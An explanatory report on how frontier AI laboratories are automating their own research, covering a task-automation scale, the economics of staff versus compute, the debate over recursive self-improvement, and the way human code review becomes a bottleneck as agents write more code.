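# Why AI laboratories are taking people out of the AI development cycle, and how far they have got

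## Where do people still work in the AI development cycle?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each new model comes out of the AI development cycle, in which a laboratory repeatedly decides what to try, designs it, builds it, runs it, analyses the result and puts what works into the next model. For most of the field's history, people drove every part of this cycle. The laboratories now give a growing share of the work to coding agents, language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little or no prompting in between. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own practice, dates this change to 2025, when the company's model Claude began to run code itself. Before then, engineers copied short snippets of code out of a chat window.

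### How a laboratory makes a model

Work starts from an architecture, which sets how many layers the neural network has, how they connect and what calculation each one performs. Current frontier models all use some form of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The laboratory also needs pre-training data, a very large body of text, code and other material that its staff collect, clean and strip of duplicates.

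In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in this material. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet follow instructions well.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, another model or a program that checks the answer. The laboratory then evaluates the model, testing what it can do, where it fails and whether it has dangerous abilities. In practice, evaluation runs alongside everything else. After release, the company has to serve the model to its customers and keep that service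 running.

Much of the research happens around these stages, in small trial runs. Researchers test ideas on small models before risking a months-long training run on them. The computing power they use for these tests is called experiment compute.

### One idea through six phases

The stages of training are a poor guide to who does what, because tasks such as writing code for an experiment occur in all of them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead divides the work by phase of research. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the taxonomy, names as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations, whose own tasks were too broad for the purpose.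 One of its tasks for computer researchers, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly the whole job.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its pre-training data contained fewer near-identical copies of worked solutions.

In the Decide phase, somebody has to pick this idea over dozens of others and give it some compute for experiments. An agent can search earlier papers, propose rival ideas and argue for a ranking, but people still make the choice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking ideas and allocating compute as typical tasks of a research scientist rather than a research engineer. The paper reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

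Designing an experiment to test a hunch means deciding how many small models to train, what to compare them with, and what result would count as success. Agents can do this within limits that people set. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose an open question in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and agents then designed every experiment.

The next step is to build the filter that removes the copies, as well as the scripts that train and test the small models. Agents now write most of this code. The researcher describes what she wants, and the agent writes the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. The researcher then reads the result and asks for changes.

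Epoch AI divides the Run phase into watching runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. The account comes from the company itself, which presumably chose one of its better examples.

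If the models trained on the filtered data score two points higher in mathematics, an agent can plot the scores and compute the margin of error within minutes. The Analyze stage also includes the harder task of deciding whether to believe the gain, since the filter may have caused it by changing the mix of subjects in the data. Agents are weaker at this. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a trial in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results, partly because the evidence did not support the conclusions.

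Last, the researcher has to report the finding to the colleagues who will decide whether the filter goes into the next model. Agents readily draft such reports, but the reviewers in that trial found the prose dense and so hedged that it obscured what the agents had done. Some of this work may disappear. Epoch AI points out that agents might not need a summary memo if they can pass findings to one another in some other way.

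### A scale from AL0 to AL5

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic and others write these levels as AL0 to AL5. The descriptions below condense Epoch AI's rubric. The examples are illustrative and do not come from its ratings.

| Level | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | A research lead divides next month's chips among teams without consulting a model |
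| AL1 | Occasional convenience, such as lookups or polishing text | A researcher asks a chatbot for earlier papers on duplicate removal and reads them herself |
| AL2 | Real speedups on parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A researcher writes the filter and takes a few functions from a model |
| AL3 | Large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent writes the filter and the training script; the researcher corrects each and fits them together |
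| AL4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An engineer asks an agent why training jobs crash, and it returns with the cause and a tested fix |
| AL5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | A system finds that the filter deletes useful text, repairs it, tests the repair and puts it into use unasked |

Levels apply to individual tasks, so the same researcher may work at AL1 on one task and at AL4 on another in the same day. The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for the human role, because the agent takes over coordinating the task from the person.

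The first ratings are their authors' judgement, which they call "quite subjective". They built the task list from a literature review and brainstorming, and asked readers to correct it. They also concede that a list of what human researchers do today would miss any progress AI systems made by a quite different route. Epoch AI publishes the newsletter with a notice that its posts represent only their authors' views. Even so, Anthropic has used the scale to build an index of its own research, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August 2026.

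### Why checkable work goes first

Automation has not spread evenly over the six phases, and the main reason is the cost of checking. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check cheaply and reliably. Anthropic sets Claude such a task with every new model: it supplies code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Since a program can do the timing and the checking, the agent can rewrite, run, measure and try again without waiting for anyone. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to 4 times. (Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, and that nobody should read it as the speedup of a real training run.)

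Easy checking also helps during training, because it supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs. A laboratory can therefore have a model practise verifiable tasks in enormous numbers. When no program can check the work, laboratories often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. This lets a model practise more kinds of task, but the reliability of the grades depends on the judge.

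Toner and colleagues call the opposite kind of work "messy". Its specification is vague, it depends on a lot of context or on dealing with people, and its success is hard to measure. Messy tasks are also expensive to turn into benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, so benchmarks contain few of them. The workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or for setting research strategy. A model's rising scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well it can do the most senior research work.

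Researchers anticipated the order in which the work would be automated. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, who disagreed widely about the pace but all expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of automation over the following five years. They did not expect AI to take over creating hypotheses or analysing results in that time.

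The work left to people is largely research taste, or judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. This judgement is hard to check because the outcome is known only much later. A laboratory may not find out whether the duplicate filter was worth a month of computing until the next model is finished, and nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have yielded.

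Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this work, choosing the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But this sample favoured the models, because the person had gone wrong in every case. At 127 other moments, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models can often help a researcher who is going wrong, but they are still some way from choosing next steps as well as a good researcher.

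People disagree about how much this gap matters. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Sceptics, in Toner and colleagues' account, reply that the tasks AI has taken over so far were unusually easy to define and assess, so quick progress on them only leads to the next obstacle. The record so far is consistent with both views.

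### Three claims that people confuse

People arguing about automated research often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI helps with AI research, that AI could do all of it, and that progress would then speed up by itself.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, finds that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI development. It adds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, both of which full automation would require.

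*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research as automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might keep their jobs even then, because of regulation or slow adoption. The paper separately defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on how strongly better models raise the rate of further improvement, for which the paper derives a formal condition.

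Fully automating AI research would not necessarily speed it up. Even if agents replaced every researcher, progress could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if the agents had to wait for chips. The mathematician I. J. Good passed over this possibility in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Research could also speed up substantially while people are still doing part of it. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and criticised the company's argument for missing this possibility.

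The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) adds to the confusion because writers use it for all three claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR sort the current uses in a note on their paper. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and contributors to the web forum LessWrong apply the term to any feedback in which models' capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to raise the growth rate. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. RSI began years ago by the loosest definition but has not begun by Favaro and Clark's.

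Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, takes a position in between. A gain counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) if it leaves the system better able to produce further gains, but repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Wen finds that systems have achieved this in limited settings, but that existing studies do not show that improvement reliably accelerates. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticises the whole idea because it is unclear what the "self" refers to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers one answer by treating RSI as a property of the entire research system, of which AI is one part, that begins when the feedback starts to amplify itself.

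Company statements about recursive self-improvement (RSI) may use the term loosely. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist in *2027*, a personal newsletter. He explained that researchers and models were building the next models together, which is RSI only in the loose sense. OpenAI publishes an "RSI Index", on which its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The index covers tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject. It measures how well a model can take part in AI research, but not whether the improved model is better at making the next improvement. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights.

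### Who answers for the result

A laboratory can take people out of a step but keep them responsible for it. At AL4 no researcher types the code for the duplicate filter, but a researcher approves it, a research lead decides that it goes into the next model, and both are responsible if the filter ruins the data. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), another Chinese overview, gives second-hand figures for Google that show how large the gap between writing code and being responsible for it can be. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests, the bundles of changes engineers submit for approval, involve little human interaction.

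Laboratories can also hand the review of code changes over to AI. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. Toner and colleagues observe that researchers already struggle to fully understand the output of AI systems, and expect researchers to have less time for review as the work speeds up. An engineer who approves a change without the time or knowledge to reject it is still responsible for it, but has very little control over what goes into the model.

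## What does human work cost a laboratory compared with computing?

How much a laboratory can save by handing its researchers' work to agents depends on how much of its spending goes to their pay. A research budget has four main parts: staff, experiment compute, the final training runs of released models, and inference compute, which is the computing that runs trained models, including those that work as research agents. Outsiders have rough estimates for the first three, but Cunningham and colleagues, who collected the existing figures, found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

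### How the budget divides

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the full development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They calculated staff costs by counting the contributors each company listed, guessing how much of their working time went into the model, and multiplying by typical industry pay. They then added the cost of chips and energy for both experiments and final training. When pay included equity (company shares), staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Cunningham and colleagues round the staff share to about a third.

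Much of this is guesswork, as the paper acknowledges. For three of the models, it assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of full-time hours on the project, with a range of 5% to 80%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%. Google listed 941 contributors for that model, against 284 for GPT-4, and its chips were cheap because Google develops its own.

The staff share also depends on how hardware is priced. Chips keep some of their value after a training run, so the paper counted only the value they lost as part of each model's cost. Pricing final training runs at cloud rental rates instead made them about twice as expensive on average. If computing costs doubled in the same way across all of development, a budget with one part staff to two parts computing would become one to four, and the staff share would fall from a third to a fifth.

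All four models also date from 2023 or earlier, and budgets are much larger now. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

More recent figures come from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted their expenses into categories and did the same for Anthropic using press reports. The table converts Epoch AI's dollar figures into shares of spending.

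| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

These payrolls cover the whole company, so they overstate the cost of research staff. Even so, pay makes up only 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they rest on the company's own projections from December 2025, as reported by the news site The Information, and because Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs. Even if all of those staff and other costs were researchers' pay, staff would account for only 41% of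 the combined spending.

R&D compute covers experiments as well as final training runs, and the final runs are the smaller part. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. For these two Chinese companies, they estimated how many calculations it took to train each released model, converted the totals into hours of chip time and multiplied by an assumed rental price.

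The estimates have wide margins of error. Hailuo 02 alone accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the company's final-run share to 12.2%. The remaining money paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data (training data that a model writes or transforms) and for training models that the companies never released. Still, at all three companies most R&D compute goes to work other than the final runs, and people largely decide what that work is.

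### A cluster that waits overnight

To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues assumed total pay of $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000, based on two websites that collect pay data. Base salaries ranged only from $140,000 to $160,000, so nearly all of the spread came from equity. The data average over many roles, including ordinary software engineers at Google, and date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the most sought-after researchers earn today.

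A laboratory can have good reason to pay one person far more than the median, because researchers decide how it uses its computing power. MiniMax and Z.ai spend $2.50 to $3 on R&D compute for every dollar of pay. If a research lead allocates $100 million of experiment compute a year, and wastes 5 percentage points less of it on dead ends than the next-best candidate would, she saves the laboratory $5 million a year, about fifteen times the median pay above.

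Her absence can be expensive for the same reason. Suppose a test run on 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, ends at six in the evening with an ambiguous result, and nobody starts another run until she looks at it at ten the next morning. Denain and Wu assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At $2, the cluster costs $20,000 an hour, so the 16 idle hours cost $320,000. Across the full price range, they cost between $240,000 and $480,000.

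If she earns the median and works 2,000 hours a year, she makes $165 an hour, so the laboratory could have paid her $2,640 to stay up all night. The delay wastes about as much money as she earns in a year. An hour of her time would cost as much as an hour of the cluster only if she earned $40 million a year.

This is the worst case, though. If equally useful jobs are queued, the machines can run those overnight and the laboratory loses almost nothing, although her own project still falls a day behind. A laboratory that rents chips by the hour can also stop renting them, but one that owns its chips, or has reserved them for years, pays much the same whether they run or not.

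OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use its agents, describes a real case in which chips were moved to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure research environments because early tests suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

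If other jobs filled the overnight cluster to the same extent, the direct loss would shrink from $320,000 to $48,000, which is still eighteen times the cost of keeping the researcher at her desk. But OpenAI's figure shows only that teams claimed the chips. Their jobs may have been worth less than the work they replaced, and the teams had days rather than hours to rearrange their plans.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how often a large cluster waits for a person. Denain and Wu write that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. They don't estimate how much of this lost time is due to people.

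An agent that works through the night could recover some of this loss. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one. In the example, a 35% chance of starting the right run at six in the evening would be worth $112,000. This is a rough estimate, because the OpenAI figure covers launches of every kind and doesn't measure whether the agent chose the right experiment. When the agent fails, the laboratory is no worse off than after an idle night, unless the bad run displaces useful jobs or misleads the researcher in the morning.

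### The price of the substitute

OpenAI has published the value of its researchers' coding agent use, calculated at the list prices outside customers pay for the same models. The August and October figures below come directly from OpenAI. The July figure comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования*, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

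| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | Not available |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A tenth of them use more than the 90th percentile.

Cottier and colleagues' median pay figure comes to $1,320 a day, assuming 250 working days a year. The median researcher's agents cost less than half as much as the researcher in August, slightly more in September, and 1.8 times as much in October. At the 90th percentile they cost more than 17 times as much. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports a projection by the consultancy Gartner that spending on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill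 customers, could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. At list prices, OpenAI's researchers appear to have passed that point already.

But OpenAI does not pay list prices, and Mink points out in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that the figures do not show its internal costs. For comparison, Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% for 2025 means that about 60 cents of every dollar its customers paid went on computing. If the same held for OpenAI, the October median would cost the company about $1,440 a day, still a little more than the assumed pay.

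Whether this lower figure is right depends on how scarce chips are. If OpenAI has more customers than it can serve, it gives up the list price it could have earned from each chip that runs a researcher's agents. If it has chips to spare, the agents cost it little beyond electricity.

Token prices also change quickly. One index in the ITPro article fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. Uber, which does pay the market price, used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped what its staff could spend.

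None of these sums includes the value of the agents' output. OpenAI counts an "agent-workday" for every eight hours that an agent runs, and recorded 5.7 per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. This count measures only how long agents run, regardless of whether they solve the problem.

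METR (2026) compared agents with human labour by their results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

METR then had agents work on the same problem and looked for the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, which it calls the agent's "expenditure horizon". Agents are better value below this budget and people are above it. Agents find the easy gains cheaply but run out of ideas sooner than people do.

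In six runs that started from a contest record set in March 2026, the expenditure horizon was between $0 and $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvements that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. On this problem, the agents could replace only a few days of paid work before a person became cheaper. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use agents, and stronger models have appeared since.

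In most of these runs, the experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. The agents had constant access to four machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and ran many tests, which METR thinks was wasteful. The human estimate counts only labour, so the comparison may be unfair to the agents, though METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizon much. A laboratory that replaces a person with an agent still has to pay for the experiments.

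### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. On a separate question about headcount, the median answer was 40% of the team.

The headcount answer is less favourable to agents than it seems. In a team of ten on the median pay above, four people cost $330,000 for three months. At the October median, agents for all ten would cost $1.5 million at list prices, more than four times as much. If the agents are worth as much as four colleagues, paying for them makes sense only if those colleagues are worth much more than they earn, or if OpenAI's real costs are far below its list prices.

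The answer about compute is easier to reconcile with the cost of the agents. A team that rents about 1,150 chips at $2 an hour spends $5 million on them in three months, and 30% of that is $1.5 million, the same as the agents' list price. For a team with more chips, 30% of them would cost more than the agents. Researchers would also give up a smaller share of their compute than of their colleagues, which suggests that they would miss a tenth of their chips more than a tenth of their team.

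These are answers to a hypothetical question, though, and the people who gave them pay for neither staff nor computing. They may also have thought only about the next three months, when a team could still use ideas from colleagues who had left. In a smaller, more direct poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The older model is a severe handicap, so the poll doesn't show that they would trade an engineer for the newest model if they could otherwise have both.

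### Wages or compute

On these figures, a laboratory has more to gain from better use of its compute than from lower wages. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 and $72 million on its entire staff. Getting the same results with 10% less compute would save it about $18 million, as much as dismissing a quarter of its employees. At MiniMax, the same improvement would be worth about 30% of the payroll. Wages would matter more for a company with few chips and many engineers.

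OpenAI's spending suggests the same thing. The company kept its researchers and added agents that, at list prices, now cost more than the median pay assumed here. This makes more sense as a way to help each researcher put more compute to good use than as a way to cut the wage bill. It is less certain whether the agents achieve this. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown a great deal, and more experiments may include more bad ones.

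## Why does human work become the slow step?

More agents and more chips help a laboratory only while its people can keep up with them. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours a cluster can run, and people can't extend it much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose developers roughly doubled their output with AI. The developers worked about one extra day a month, and activity outside normal hours rose only from 7% to 11%.

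### Attention, hiring and handovers

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a researcher's attention before it can go on. She can keep at most seven such agents busy, because by the time she has dealt with the seventh, the first is waiting again. If the agents could work for two hours between questions, she could run 25. But two hours of work usually leaves more to read, and if she needs 20 minutes to understand it, her limit is seven again. If she is in a meeting, each agent stops when it next needs her.

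OpenAI's researchers are already working near this kind of limit. In October, the company recorded 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, so the average researcher needs at least two agents running around the clock. These agents still need attention. OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

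People also need time to learn an unfamiliar system before they can repair it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic's explanation is that people struggle to hold so much of other people's code in mind at once.

Hiring gives a laboratory more human attention, but slowly. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, a rate the Financial Times put at about 12 people a day. Even if nobody left, 44% of the staff would be newcomers, and they would have to learn the company's systems from colleagues who are already short of time. An agent can start work at once. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI,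 told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern.

A larger staff also has more handovers to manage. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Each time a researcher needs help from another team, her work joins that team's queue, and somebody there has to put other work aside.

Agents seem to have removed some of these handovers at OpenAI. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support during 2026, and as far as the company knows, they did not take their questions to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at the troubleshooting office hours held by several teams. One of those teams stopped the sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. However, OpenAI did not measure whether researchers solved their problems faster or whether the agents' answers were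 as good as a colleague's.

Coding agents can also create more work for people. Scientific American describes engineers who end up helping co-workers finish software that AI left incomplete, and open-source projects whose core developers lose time to poor AI-driven submissions.

### Compute per researcher

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of about two to three each year between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If a laboratory's compute grew at that rate, its compute per employee rose by 10% a year if staff tripled annually (3.3 ÷ 3) and by 65% if staff doubled (3.3 ÷ 2). Over three years, compute per employee would grow to between 1.3 and 4.5 times its original level.

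The gap between growth in compute and growth in staff may be narrowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If that rate holds, annual growth in the total stock will approach the same factor. In a laboratory whose compute grew that fast, compute per employee would rise by 25% a year if staff doubled annually and fall by 17% a year if staff tripled.

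Figures for individual companies suggest a larger gap. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly staff growth at 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts yearly growth in compute spending at 3x for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. These figures imply that compute spending per employee grows by about 50% a year at OpenAI and 67% at Anthropic.

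These figures are all per employee, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that total headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers. If a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, compute per researcher rises faster than compute per employee.

A researcher who gets more compute doesn't necessarily have more decisions to make, since she can run larger experiments. But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. By one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. A researcher who kept her experiments at the same quality could therefore run 3.3 to 5 times as many each year, and would have to plan and interpret them all.

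Agents have increased the load much faster than chips have. OpenAI's agent-workdays per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced a similar problem because extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and the formula named after him applies to any job made up of successive steps.

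Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share *p* of it can go *s* times faster, and the remaining 1 − *p* cannot. The faster part now takes *p*/*s*, so the job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents can do 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast as people (*p* = 0.9, *s* = 10), they need 9 hours for that work and people still need 10 for the rest. The project then takes 19 hours, a speedup of about 5.3. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the 10 human hours, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), or 10. If agents can do only half of the project (*p* = 0.5, *s* = 10), it takes 55 hours, a speedup of about 1.8, and the maximum is 2.

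The next table shows what happens to the first project as the agents improve.

| Speed of agents | Agent hours | Human hours | Human share of total time | Time saved by halving the human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 90 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 | 53% | 26% |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10 | 92% | 46% |

The people work at the same speed in every row. At first, their 10 hours matter little to a manager looking for delays. Once the agents are a hundred times faster, doubling their speed again would save only 4% of the remaining time, so almost any further improvement has to come from the human hours. If the laboratory automates half of those hours, the other half becomes the next target for the same reason.

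Running several projects at once does not remove the ceiling. A researcher can review one project while agents work on another, so she no longer has to wait for them. But if each project needs 10 hours of her time, she can finish only four in a 40-hour week. If each project used to take her 100 hours, her output is ten times what it was, which is the same ceiling as before.

The formula also assumes that the amount of human work stays the same. If faster agents produce more code and people need 20 hours instead of 10 to check it, the speedup in the first case falls from 5.3 to 3.4.

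### What happened to code review

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. Human review became a bottleneck, which the company explains by citing Amdahl's law. Anthropic does not report how long changes waited for a reviewer.

In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the automated reviewer it now uses would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. People had missed all of these bugs, so the tool seems useful as an addition to human review. The test doesn't show whether the tool would catch the bugs that people do find, which a laboratory would need to know before dropping the human reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say how often the tool raises false alarms.

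He and colleagues studied a company outside the AI laboratories whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Their records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

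To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The average effect of adoption also ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, so it is much less certain how much AI raised output than that it did.

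The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Yet the median reviewer still commented on only about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

The company kept up mostly by having people review a smaller share of code changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

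Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that share is a coarse measure that misses slower damage to the code. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

The pattern is less clear in public code from AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account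 for it.

The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of the difference between them and other contributors comes from who they are.

### How much of the extra code gets released

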